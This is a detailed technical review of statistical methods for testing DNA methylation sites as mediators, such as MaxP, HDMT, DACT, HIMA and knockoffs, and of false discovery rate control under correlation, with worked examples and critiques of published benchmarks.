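Miles and Chambaz (2021), in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*, found a way to avoid MaxP's excess caution without estimating any shares. To test one site at the 5% level:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal intervals.
2. Find the interval that contains p_α and the one that contains p_β.
3. Report mediation if they are the same interval.

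If alpha is zero, p_α is equally likely to land in any of the 20 intervals, wherever p_β is, so the chance of a match is exactly 5%. The same argument applies if beta is zero. The test finds everything that MaxP finds, because MaxP requires both p-values to lie in the first interval. It is also minimax optimal, meaning that no other valid test has higher power in the worst case.

The other 19 intervals are harder to defend, because p-values of 0.97 and 0.98 also count as evidence of mediation even though neither suggests an effect. Miles and Chambaz suggest also requiring both z-scores to exceed some minimum size, which reduces power slightly. Oddly, a site can also pass when the researcher tests 1,000 sites but fail when she tests 999, because the intervals change width.

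The extra power matters more for a single test than for a large search. Miles and Chambaz used data from 128 patients with schizophrenia to test whether cognitive therapy improved self-esteem through working memory. MaxP gave a p-value of 0.115 and the new test gave 0.039, though the estimated effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. In a large search, the intervals are so narrow that two p-values rarely fall in the same one unless both are tiny. At the example site above, the p-values 0.001 and 0.0004 fall in the same interval only if the intervals are at least 0.001 wide, so the new test does no better than MaxP.

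### The Normative Aging Study

Miles and Chambaz also reanalysed data from the Normative Aging Study, which follows men in eastern Massachusetts, to find which of 484,613 CpG sites mediate the effect of smoking on lung function. DACT's developers had reported 19 sites at an FDR of 5%. The minimax-optimal test found only five of these.

Miles and Chambaz doubt the 14 for two reasons. Earlier research doesn't appear to have linked any of them to smoking or lung cancer, whereas it had linked all of the other five. When Miles and Chambaz reran one of Du and colleagues' simulations, DACT again produced over 22 times as many false positives as it should have at the smallest threshold, while their own test was almost exactly calibrated.

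The first reason is weak, since it would count against any new discovery. The second is better, although 22 is the wrong multiplier for this study. If the 19 sites came from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, their p-values were below about 0.000002. At that threshold, there should be about one false positive among 484,613 sites. In the rerun, DACT's false positive rate was 6.5 times too high at 0.00001 and 16.5 times too high at 0.000001. Applied to the Normative Aging Study, those multipliers would mean roughly 6 to 16 false sites among the 19. This estimate is rough because the real data may not resemble the simulation, but 14 false findings are quite believable.

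The minimax-optimal test's failure to find the 14 sites adds little evidence that they are false positives. MaxP, with the same kind of FDR correction, found the same five sites as the minimax-optimal test, which therefore showed no advantage in power here. Testing the 14 sites in another group of people would be more informative.

### From p-values to probabilities

Instead of asking how often a non-mediator would look this good, one can estimate the probability that a particular site is a non-mediator. This is its local false discovery rate (lfdr). Roy and Zhang (2024), in *Powerful Large-scale Inference in High Dimensional Mediation Analysis*, build their method, MLFDR, on it. Let f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁ be how likely the site's two estimates are in each of the three null cases and for a real mediator, and let π₁₁ be the share of real mediators. Then

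lfdr = (π₀₀ f₀₀ + π₀₁ f₀₁ + π₁₀ f₁₀) / (π₀₀ f₀₀ + π₀₁ f₀₁ + π₁₀ f₁₀ + π₁₁ f₁₁)

MLFDR sorts the sites from lowest to highest lfdr and reports the longest list whose average lfdr is at most the target FDR. If five sites have lfdrs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 and the target is 5%, it reports the first four, whose average is 0.0425. The fourth site is included even though it has a 10% chance of being a false discovery.

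Averaging in this way can find more real mediators than p-values can when most effects go in the same direction. For example, if smoking mostly lowers methylation, a site where methylation falls is more credible than one where it rises by the same amount, but a two-sided p-value is the same for both.

The drawback of MLFDR is that it relies on assumptions about effects that nobody has observed. It assumes that the sizes of the real effects follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, and that alpha and beta are independent within each case. It then estimates the shares, averages and spreads by maximum likelihood. In Roy and Zhang's simulations, which mostly followed this model, MLFDR controlled the FDR and had more power than HDMT and DACT, especially with many real effects. The three methods performed about equally when the mediator's effect depended on the level of exposure.

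In data from 798 lung cancer patients, MLFDR reported 272 mediated pathways at an FDR of 5%, while HDMT reported one and DACT none. The exposure was years of smoking, and the outcome at each methylation site was the activity of the corresponding gene. When Roy and Zhang permuted the data to remove any real mediation, none of the three methods reported any pathways, which is reassuring about double nulls. But if the permutation broke both links at every site, it left no partial nulls, which are the more likely source of false findings. We can't tell from this check whether the 272 pathways reflect a real gain in power or a poorly fitting model.

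Methods based on the lfdr can also rank sites with weaker evidence above sites with stronger evidence. Sun, McCaw and Lin (2023), in *Testing a Large Number of Composite Null Hypotheses*, looked for genes whose activity mediates the effect of inherited variants on lung cancer. One gene had z-scores of 2.85 and −4.40 for the two effects tested, and another had 2.65 and −4.18. The effects had the same directions in both genes, and the evidence for each was stronger in the first. Yet one flexible lfdr method gave the first gene an lfdr of 0.170 and the second 0.148, and reported only the second. Across about 203,000 combinations of variant and gene, each of three such methods produced more than 8,000 results of this kind.

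Sun and colleagues' model, csmGmm, rules out these contradictions by assuming that positive and negative effects of a given size are equally common, and that the typical effects at real mediators are at least as large as those at partial nulls. The first assumption is natural for inherited variants, because the sign of an effect depends on which version of the gene the researcher happens to count. It is less natural for smoking, where it discards information about direction that can help MLFDR.

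In simulations with 100,000 sites and a target FDR of 10%, csmGmm generally stayed within the target. DACT exceeded it when effects were strong or common. HDMT stayed well below it and lost considerable power in some settings. csmGmm had similar power to the other methods, slightly lower in the simulations that varied the strength of the effects and the highest in those that varied how common the effects were. In the lung cancer data, five of the gene pathways appeared in the results of more than one method, and csmGmm reported three of those five.

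### Screening out the double nulls first

Most sites are double nulls, and each one tested makes the correction for multiple testing stricter. A researcher could discard the obvious double nulls and correct only for the remaining sites. If 5,000 of 100,000 sites remained, the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 0.0000005 to 0.00001. Normally this is invalid if the screening and the testing use the same data, because the remaining sites include some that passed the screen by chance.

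Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, get around this by splitting the information in each pair of p-values. Call the smaller one s and the larger one l. If both effects are zero, then once s is known, l is equally likely to be anywhere between s and 1. Its relative position in that range therefore carries no information about s, and the two make separate tests:

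1. Screen with 1 − (1 − s)², which is small if at least one effect looks real.
2. Test the survivors with (l − s) / (1 − s), which is small if the larger p-value is close to the smaller one.

At the example site, the screening score is 0.0008 and the test score is 0.0006. The second formula alone would have the same flaw as the minimax-optimal test, since p-values of 0.97 and 0.98 are also close together, but the screening step removes such sites.

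Xu and Chan use the data to set the screening cutoff. They estimate how many sites have at least one real effect, then choose a cutoff that should keep nearly all of those sites but never more than half of all sites. They then apply a standard FDR procedure to the sites that pass. They report good power across a wide range of settings, in comparisons with HDMT, DACT and a newer variant of DACT.

The proof of FDR control assumes that null p-values at different sites are independent and that every real effect has a p-value close to zero. These assumptions need to hold only as the sample grows, and the second can fail in a small study. Suppose alpha is zero and a weak but real beta has a p-value of 0.01. The site then passes the second test if p_α is just above or just below 0.01. For a small threshold t, the chance of that is nearly 2t, so the false positive rate at such sites would be almost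 double the intended rate.

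## How do genomic methods select mediators jointly, and how well do they do it?

Testing one mediator at a time can mistake a bystander for a mediator. Suppose smoking changes methylation at two neighbouring sites and only one of them affects the lungs. The other site is still associated with lung function, because its methylation rises and falls with its neighbour's. Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*, therefore recommend one model of the outcome that contains all the mediators:

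Y = a constant + β₁M₁ + β₂M₂ + … + β_pM_p + γX + noise

Each beta is now the effect of one mediator with the exposure and all the other mediators held fixed, so the bystander's beta is zero. The alphas don't change, because each mediator still has its own regression on the exposure.

### Why one regression can't hold every site

Current methylation chips measure more than 800,000 sites, but a large study has only a few thousand people. Ordinary regression fits coefficients by minimising the squared errors. If there are more coefficients than people, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and many of them assign effects to sites that have none. A perfect fit also leaves no errors from which to estimate the noise, so standard errors and p-values can't be calculated.

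The estimates become imprecise well before that point. With 2,366 people and 2,000 uncorrelated sites, the standard error of each beta would be about 2.5 times as large as with a single site, and correlation between sites would make it even larger.

Three widely used methods get around this by first screening the sites to shorten the list. They then fit a penalised regression to the sites that remain and test each one for mediation. The methods are HIMA (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2016, *Estimating and testing high-dimensional mediation effects in epigenetic studies*), HDMA (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Mediation Effects in High-Dimensional Epigenetic Studies*) and HIMA2 (Perera, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *HIMA2*).

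### Screening

Sure independence screening scores every site separately and keeps the highest scorers. HIMA and HIMA2 keep 2N / log N sites, where N is the number of people and the logarithm is natural. With 2,366 people, that is 610 of 860,000 sites. Gao and colleagues keep half as many. The name refers to a theorem that the probability of keeping every real signal approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that each signal is strong enough to detect on its own. In a study of a few hundred people, screening often drops real mediators, and which ones it drops depends on the score.

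HIMA and HDMA rank sites by the size of beta, while HIMA2 ranks them by the size of alpha times beta. The table gives the approximate chance that each ranking keeps a real mediator. The calculation assumes 300 people and 5,000 uncorrelated sites, of which each ranking keeps 105, and uses the noise levels from Perera and colleagues' simulations.

| Alpha | Beta | Survives ranking by beta | Survives ranking by the product |
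|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | over 99% | just under 80% |

Ranking by beta usually drops the mediator in the first row, although its indirect effect is the largest of the three. It also selects sites that affect the outcome but are unrelated to the exposure. Ranking by the product does worse only in the last row, where alpha is so small that non-mediators can rank above the real mediator if both their estimates are moderately large by chance. This loss matters less than it seems because, with 300 people, an alpha of 0.05 is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the site would rarely pass the later test of alpha anyway.

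The simulations by Perera and colleagues are consistent with this. Their weakest mediator had an alpha and a beta of 0.15, as in the second row. On average, HIMA underestimated its indirect effect by 64% and HDMA by 62%, largely because a mediator that isn't selected gets an estimate of zero. HIMA2 underestimated it by 19%.

### Penalised regression

Several hundred candidates are still too many for ordinary regression to estimate precisely. Penalised regression adds a penalty for large coefficients to the squared errors, so a site keeps a non-zero beta only if it reduces the squared errors by more than it increases the penalty.

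The lasso penalizes each beta by λ times its absolute value. When sites are uncorrelated, this moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount, and any estimate smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. The drawback is that estimates of large, real effects shrink too.

HIMA uses the minimax concave penalty, which presses small coefficients towards zero about as hard as the lasso does but eases off as they grow. Above a certain size, by default 3λ, it stops pressing altogether. With λ = 0.1 and uncorrelated, standardised sites, the two penalties turn the ordinary estimates into these:

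| Ordinary estimate | Lasso | Minimax concave penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

HIMA then refits an ordinary regression on the sites with non-zero coefficients to get their p-values. It assigns every other site a p-value of 1.

HDMA and HIMA2 use the debiased lasso, which undoes the shrinkage and gives every candidate a p-value. For each site:

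1. Fit a lasso to the outcome, with all the candidates in it.
2. Fit a second lasso that predicts this site's methylation from the other candidates, and keep the part it can't predict.
3. Subtract from the outcome whatever the first lasso attributes to the other sites.
4. Estimate beta from how closely the remainder follows the unpredicted part of this site.

The error in this estimate is approximately normal, so the estimate can be used to compute a p-value. HDMA also detects mediators more reliably than HIMA when sites are correlated. In simulations with 600 people and 1,000 sites, Gao and colleagues found that both methods detected one of the mediators about 97% of the time when the sites were uncorrelated. When neighbouring sites had a correlation of 0.8, HDMA detected it 95% of the time and HIMA 73%.

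### The final test

All three methods finish with the joint significance test, MaxP, but handle multiple testing differently. HIMA applies a Bonferroni correction to the sites left after its penalized regression. HIMA2 controls the FDR using HDMT's weighted null distribution. Gao and colleagues called a site a mediator if its p-value was below 0.05, with no correction.

*Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* (Lin, 2026) adds a fourth method, HDMTS, which works in the opposite order. It first runs HDMT on each site separately, then puts the sites that pass at an FDR of 5% into one regression. Stepwise selection then adds or removes sites as long as this improves the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and applies a fixed penalty for each site. The penalty is small enough that a single useless site has about a 16% chance of improving the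 score. Finally, HDMTS removes sites until none of those left has more than 80% of its variation predicted by the others.

| Method | Ranks or filters sites by | Joint regression | Correction in Lin's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMA | beta | minimax concave penalty, then refit | Bonferroni |
| HDMA | beta | debiased lasso | FDR |
| HIMA2 | alpha × beta | debiased lasso | FDR, HDMT's null |
| HDMTS | HDMT's test | stepwise selection | FDR, before the regression |

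### Testing on the data that chose the candidates

All four methods compute their final p-values on the same people they used to pick the candidates, which makes the p-values too small. Suppose that none of 860,000 sites affects the outcome. The 610 with the largest betas will still have p-values below about 0.0007 by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 610 tests sets the threshold at 0.00008, which should let through 0.05 sites on average. But the 610 were chosen from 860,000 sites, about 70 of which fall below that threshold by chance, and all 70 are on the short list. The joint regression changes these p-values somewhat but doesn't remove the bias. Clark-Boucher and colleagues warn that HIMA's refitted p-values are likely to be too small, and Lin treats those from HDMTS as descriptive only.

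The test of alpha gives some protection because HIMA and HDMA don't use alpha to choose candidates, and the errors in alpha and beta are independent. A site that the exposure doesn't affect therefore has no more than the stated chance of passing. The risk comes from sites with a real alpha and no beta. If the exposure changes methylation at 1% of the 860,000 sites, and the study is large enough to detect this, about 0.7 false mediators will pass on average instead of 0.05. Ranking by the product of alpha and beta biases both p-values. It may also make HIMA2's correction inaccurate, because HDMT estimates the share of useless sites by counting large p-values, and the screen has removed many of them.

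Sample splitting repairs the p-values:

1. Divide the people at random into two halves.
2. Screen and fit the penalised regression on the first half, to get a short list.
3. Estimate alpha and beta for the listed sites on the second half.
4. Correct for the number of sites on the list.

Noise in the second half of the data did not affect the list, so a useless site on the list is no more likely to look good there than any other useless site. A short list of model components needs checking on new prompts for the same reason. Splitting the data does not help if the list from the first half omits a real mediator, because that mediator's bystanders will then have non-zero betas in the second half too.

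Splitting the sample reduces power because halving it multiplies the standard errors by 1.4. An effect five standard errors from zero in the full sample is only about 3.5 from zero in the second half. The list also depends on the random split. Researchers can repeat the split many times and use twice the median p-value for each site, which is valid but conservative.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) screened and tested mediators without a split in *Differential DNA methylation in blood as potential mediator*, a study of air pollution and Alzheimer's disease. They measured 661,869 sites in 536 people and kept the 1,967 with p-values below 0.05 for both alpha and beta. If no site had either link, chance alone would produce about 1,655. They then kept the 898 whose indirect effect had the expected sign and ran five methods on them, counting any site with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. DACT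 reported 111 sites, HIMA 13, HIMA2 nine, HDMA five and a related method, MedFix, four. Nine sites appeared in the results of two methods, and none in more.

Ma and colleagues then tested the nine individually with another form of mediation analysis and confirmed eight. This was almost guaranteed, because they used the same 536 people, in whom all nine had already passed single-site tests of alpha and beta.

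Choosing the method after seeing the results adds to the bias. The guide to the current HIMA software, *High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis*, recommends trying different penalties to find the best one for the data. A researcher who does that also needs fresh data for the final test.

### Lin's benchmark

Simulations can measure how much these problems matter, because they give the error rate of the whole procedure, including the selection. Lin simulated 1,000 or 5,000 sites in 300 or 600 people. The correlation between neighbouring sites was 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and correlations fell with distance. Lin ran each of the 16 settings 1,000 times. Five sites were real mediators, with alphas and betas between 0.15 and 0.35. One site had only a beta, one had only an alpha, and the rest had neither. The target FDR was 5%, except for HIMA, which used Bonferroni at 0.05.

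HIMA and HDMA kept the average false discovery proportion below 5% throughout. HIMA2 did too, except when there were many sites per person and the sites were uncorrelated. HDMTS had the highest power at correlations of 0.25 and 0.50, but its false discovery proportion modestly exceeded the target, most clearly at 0.50. Lin explains that a correlated neighbour picks up part of a real mediator's signal, and the lenient stepwise selection then selects the neighbour too. At 0.75, the power of HDMTS fell sharply, probably because stepwise selection could no longer separate the mediators from their neighbours, while its false discovery proportion stayed near 5%. HIMA2 also generally lost power as the correlation rose.

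Perera and colleagues had earlier run HIMA, HDMA and HIMA2 on the same 16 settings, 500 times each. The table shows their results for the hardest combination, 300 people and 5,000 sites. Each cell gives the power, followed by the average false discovery proportion.

| Correlation | HIMA | HIMA2 | HDMA, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62%, 3.2% | 80%, 6.3% | 77%, 29.9% |
| 0.25 | 65%, 3.2% | 81%, 5.7% | 82%, 27.1% |
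| 0.50 | 64%, 3.4% | 76%, 3.5% | 81%, 25.3% |
| 0.75 | 52%, 3.1% | 64%, 1.0% | 79%, 17.4% |

HDMA looks unreliable here but safe in Lin's benchmark because Perera and colleagues ran it as published, without correcting for multiple testing, while Lin added an FDR cutoff. With 600 people and the same 5,000 sites, HIMA2's power rose to 81–94%, and its false discovery proportion stayed at about 2% or lower.

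Real mediators probably have weaker effects than these, so Lin repeated the simulations with smaller ones. Halving every alpha made HDMTS the most powerful method, with false discoveries generally at the intended level. Halving every beta also left it the most powerful, but its false discovery proportion ranged from 5% to 10%, and from 4% to 12% with betas at a third of their original size. Weak betas harm performance more than weak alphas because the stepwise selection uses the outcome model, where a real mediator with a weak beta is hard to keep. In these weak-signal settings, the excess of false discoveries was largest at a correlation of 0.75. All the methods returned empty lists much more often, especially with 300 people. Arranging the sites in separate correlated blocks of 100, which is closer to real methylation, barely changed how the methods compared.

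The benchmark is an easy test of false discoveries, though. Only one of its thousands of non-mediating sites has a real alpha, and sites of this kind are the most likely to become false mediators after screening by beta. In real studies, an exposure such as smoking or body weight changes methylation at many sites, so the low error rates of HIMA and HDMA may not carry over.

Power may not carry over either. Clark-Boucher and colleagues simulated 2,000 sites with correlations modelled on real methylation data. Twenty of the sites were mediators, and another 120 had only an alpha or only a beta. They gave each method a cutoff that kept its false discovery proportion below 10%. Even with 2,500 people, the best method, a Bayesian model that assumes most effects are tiny and a few are large, found only 45% of the mediators on average. HDMA came second, at about 32%. In a simulation with 1,000 people,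 a weak overall indirect effect and at least a small effect at every site, the best method found 9% of the strongest mediators.

### The Taiwan Biobank

Lin also ran the four methods on real data, to find sites that link body mass index (BMI) to fasting blood sugar. The data covered about 860,000 sites in 2,366 people without diagnosed diabetes. The only site that all four methods reported is in the gene TXNIP. The last column gives the site's estimated indirect effect, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood for each unit of BMI.

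| Method | Mediators found | Indirect effect through TXNIP |
|---|---|---|
| HDMA | 7 | 0.070 |
| HIMA | 3 | 0.067 |
| HDMTS | 2 | 0.130 |
| HIMA2 | 1 | 0.088 |

The TXNIP site is credible because earlier studies had linked lower methylation there to higher blood sugar and a greater risk of diabetes. But the estimates of its effect differ by a factor of two, and we can't tell from these data which is closest to the true effect.

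The other sites are less certain. Two methods reported a site in C7orf50, which earlier studies had also linked to diabetes, and two reported one in MRPS6, for which there is little outside evidence. No other method reported five of HDMA's seven sites. The largest p-value among the seven was 0.002, which is significant only because HDMA corrects for the number of sites on its short list rather than for all 860,000.

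HDMTS generally had the highest power in the simulations, yet it reported only two sites here. HDMT selected 73 sites, but the joint regression dropped all but two. The other 71 may not have been mediators, or the regression may have discarded real mediators that were too similar to the ones it kept.

Data from other people would help more than a fifth method. When Perera and colleagues looked for methylation sites that mediate the effect of smoking on lung function in 1,042 Americans, HIMA2 found two, one of which HIMA also found. Neither was the site that Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2016 from the Normative Aging Study. In the new data, smoking clearly affected methylation at Zhang's site, but that methylation had no significant association with lung function. The new participants were about 30 years younger on average, so their lung function may have varied too little for the association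 to be detected. Alternatively, the original finding may have been false.

### A second check, on metabolites

*Evaluating Methods for High-Dimensional Mediation in Metabolomics Data* (Hoffman, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested HIMA, HDMA and a simpler approach called "meet in the middle" on simulated data for metabolites, the small molecules in blood and tissue. "Meet in the middle" searches separately for metabolites linked to the exposure and metabolites linked to the outcome, then keeps those found in both searches. The researchers varied the number of metabolites from 200 to 600, the share of real mediators from 2% to 10%, the effect strength, the sample size and whether the metabolites were correlated, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

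The methods found from under 25% to 100% of the real mediators. They found about half or less when effects were weak and either the sample was small or the list of metabolites was long. When metabolites were correlated, all three methods tended to underestimate the total indirect effect.

When mediators are rare, most of a method's selections can be false even if its specificity, the share of non-mediators it correctly rejects, is high. Hoffman and colleagues find it reassuring that specificity was above 90% for every method. But if 12 of 600 metabolites are mediators, a method with 90% specificity wrongly selects about 59 of the other 588, so 83% of its selections are false even if it finds all 12 mediators. At 97%, the lowest specificity for meet in the middle, it wrongly selects about 18, and at least 60% of its selections are false.

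Hoffman and colleagues recommend running both HIMA and meet-in-the-middle and concentrating on the metabolites that both methods select. This should remove errors peculiar to one method, but because both methods analyse the same people, a metabolite that looks like a mediator by chance in that sample will tend to be selected by both.

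## What do correlated mediators do to these methods?

Methylation tends to rise and fall together at neighbouring CpG sites, and at distant sites that depend on the same types of blood cell. This correlation causes three problems. The number of false findings can vary widely from one study to the next. A site that is only correlated with a true mediator can be mistaken for one. And if one mediator changes another, testing each site separately can attribute the effect to the wrong one.

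### What Benjamini–Hochberg still guarantees

Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee for independent tests also holds under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a larger p-value at a useless site makes larger p-values more likely at the other sites. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, points out that one-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet this condition if no useless site is negatively correlated with any other site.

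Genomic tests are usually two-sided, because an exposure may raise or lower methylation. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the procedure also kept the FDR within its target for two-sided tests on normally distributed scores, whatever the correlations. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In it, 96% of the sites are useless and one hidden factor influences every site. High values of the factor push the scores of useless sites away from zero and pull the scores of real ones towards it. With a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

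That excess is tiny, but nobody knows how large it can get. For a target of 5%, Lei constructed cases with an FDR of about 6.3%. Wei (2026) proved in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* that, for normally distributed scores, the FDR at this target is at most about 41%, however many tests there are.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is valid under every kind of dependence. It divides the target FDR by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 860,000 sites the sum is 14.2, so a 5% FDR target means running Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.35%. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which this correction had 30% lower power than Benjamini–Hochberg. It also reports that fewer than 2% of recent methylation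 studies that named one of the three common corrections used Benjamini–Yekutieli.

Another option is the e-BH procedure, which also controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence, according to *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025). It uses e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at a useless site. With m sites and a target of q, it reports the R sites with the largest e-values, choosing the largest R for which all of them are at least m / (qR). Each false finding adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R is at most q/m times that site's e-value. Summed over all the useless sites, these bounds have an expected total of at most q, however the sites are correlated. The threshold is high, though. With 860,000 sites and a target of 5%, a site reported on its own needs an e-value of at least 17.2 million.

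### The average and the single study

Correlation makes the results of single studies stray much further from the average. Kanduri and colleagues simulated data sets with 100 observations of 10,000 features, with realistic correlations and no real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% reported nothing in more than 95% of the data sets, as it should, but in the rest it sometimes reported as many as 20% of the features. The same thing happened in real methylation data after the researchers shuffled the group labels. In data on about 65 metabolites, the procedure sometimes reported about 85% of them. So even hundreds of reported sites can all be false if the sites are correlated.

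Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains how the average can look fine. Suppose the procedure reports R of m sites, which makes its p-value cutoff τ = qR/m. If m₀ sites are useless, about m₀τ of them should fall below the cutoff by chance. Write V for the number that actually do. Then

V / R = q × (m₀ / m) × V / (m₀τ)

The last factor is the actual number of false positives divided by the expected number. Correlated sites cross the cutoff together, so this ratio can be well below 1 in most studies and far above 1 in a few. If the typical correlation between sites is 0.1, the average false discovery proportion changes by only about 1% of its nominal value, but its standard deviation is about 60% of that value.

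To get realistic noise, Sun compared random groups of liver samples across 10,000 genes, then added simulated effects. With a target of 10%, the false discovery proportion averaged 8.0% over 1,000 data sets, but 27% in the worst fifth. In a real leukaemia data set, Benjamini–Hochberg selected 1,579 of 7,128 genes at the same target, and Sun estimated that 54% were false. The estimator tends to overestimate (it averaged 11.6% on the simulated data, compared with the actual 8.0%), but even half of 54% would be far above the target.

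### Bystanders and upstream mediators

A larger study doesn't solve the other two problems. Suppose smoking raises site A by 0.5 units and site B by 0.3. Among people who smoke the same amount, A and B correlate at 0.8. Each unit of A adds 0.4 to lung damage, and B has no direct effect on the lungs.

Tested alone, A has an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is correct. B's regression leaves A out, so B's coefficient picks up 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from A, and B's indirect effect is estimated as 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096. With 500 people and a standard deviation of 1 for both smoking and the noise, both of B's p-values would typically be below 0.0000000001. No correction for multiple testing would remove B. The same misattribution pushed HDMTS over its target in Lin's benchmark.

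Whether B is a false finding depends on why the two sites are correlated. If a shared cause moves both, altering B would not affect the lungs. If instead B changes A, adding 0.8 to A for each unit of B, then smoking does part of its damage through B, and 0.096 is exactly right. A joint regression gives B a coefficient of zero in both cases, so it correctly excludes B in the first but also excludes it in the second, where B is a real mediator upstream of A. The two cases produce identical data, so no analysis of these data alone can tell them apart.

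Now suppose B also damages the lungs directly, by 0.3 per unit. Smoking then changes B, and B affects both A and lung damage, which the fourth no-confounding assumption rules out. Testing A alone gives a coefficient of 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64 and an indirect effect of 0.32, which is more than the actual indirect effect of 0.29 through both sites combined.

| Situation | Site | True effect through the site | Tested alone | Joint regression |
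|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause moves A and B | B | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| B changes A | B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |
| B changes A and the lungs | A | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B changes A and the lungs | B | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.09 |

In the last situation, the joint estimates add up to the correct total, but B's estimate omits the damage B does through A.

### Removing shared factors

If a few hidden factors cause most of the correlation, a researcher can estimate them and take them out. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, do it this way:

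1. Regress each mediator on the exposure. Keep the p-value for alpha and the residuals, which are the part of the mediator that the exposure doesn't explain.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the residuals. This finds the few patterns that account for most of the shared variation, and these serve as estimates of the factors.
3. Subtract the factors from the residuals, which leaves the part peculiar to each site.
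4. Fit a debiased lasso to the outcome, using the exposure, the factors and the peculiar parts as predictors, to get a p-value for beta.
5. Combine the two p-values with MaxP, and set the cutoff using a weighted null distribution like HDMT's.

The method assumes that each factor influences a large share of the mediators and that the mediators are only weakly correlated once the factors are removed. It also assumes that few mediators affect the outcome, and that sites with a nonzero beta but a zero alpha are rare enough to leave out of the null distribution.

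In the simulations, 250 of 500 mediators responded to the exposure, 10 of those also affected the outcome, and there were 300 people. The target FDR was 10%. These are the results for the faster of two versions of the debiasing step:

| Correlation between mediators | FDR with factors removed | FDR without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every pair | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| 0.8 for neighbours, falling with distance | 7.3% | 31.0% |
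| None | 8.5% | 15.0% |

Removing the factors reduced power only slightly, since the adjusted method still found at least 95% of the real mediators. But the unadjusted method missed the target even without correlation, so correlation doesn't explain all of its errors. The simulations also included no sites with only a beta, the case the cutoff leaves out.

Shi and colleagues then looked for sites that link age at diagnosis to the activity of MKI67, a gene that marks cell division, in 811 breast cancer samples. They screened 299,813 sites down to 1,000 and found three mediators at an FDR of 10%. They screened and tested on the same patients, and none of the three p-values would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 299,813 sites. Their biological explanations are also weak. For two of the sites, they write that age lowers methylation, but in their table of estimates age raises it.

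Factor adjustment can also remove the mechanism a researcher is looking for. If smoking harms the lungs by changing the mix of blood cells, that mix is a shared factor, and the method adjusts for it without testing it as a mediator.

### Building a knockoff

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable, used as a control for that variable. The knockoff of site A has the same correlation with every other site and every other knockoff as A does. The researcher generates it without looking at the outcome, so it has no link of its own to the outcome.

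If the sites follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, the researcher can draw all the knockoffs at once:

knockoffs = M − DΣ⁻¹M + noise

Here M is the list of a person's methylation values, and the noise has covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each site is 1 minus the correlation between that site and its knockoff. This correlation should be as low as possible, because a knockoff that nearly duplicates its site is a poor control. If two sites have a correlation of 0.8 and the same entry in D, the lowest possible correlation between each site and its knockoff is 0.6. That minimum rises to 0.9 when the two sites have a correlation of 0.95, and the method loses power.

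The researcher then fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the sites and their knockoffs, and scores how much each contributes. Bystander B's knockoff is as strongly correlated with A as B is, so B is equally likely to score higher or lower than its knockoff.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, adapt this to mediation. They calculate one such difference for alpha and one for beta, then multiply the two to get a score W. At a real mediator, both differences tend to be positive, so W tends to be positive too. At any non-mediator, at least one difference has a random sign, which gives W a random sign, so one rule covers the whole composite null.

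### The knockoff+ threshold

Suppose the researcher reports all R sites with W at or above some cutoff t. Let V₊ be the number of useless sites among them, and V₋ the number of useless sites with W at or below −t. The signs are random, so V₋ should be close to V₊. Nobody can observe V₋, but it can't exceed N₋, the number of all sites at or below −t. So N₋ / R is a cautious estimate of the false discovery proportion. The knockoff+ rule adds 1 to the count and picks the smallest t for which

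(1 + N₋) / R ≤ q

The added 1 is what makes the proof work. Because V₋ ≤ N₋,

V₊ / R = [V₊ / (1 + V₋)] × [(1 + V₋) / R] ≤ q × V₊ / (1 + V₋)

If n useless sites have independent random signs, the expected value of V₊ / (1 + V₋) is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is just under 1. The FDR is therefore at most q for a fixed cutoff, and a further argument extends this to a cutoff chosen from the data. Without the added 1, the ratio would be infinite when V₋ is zero and V₊ isn't.

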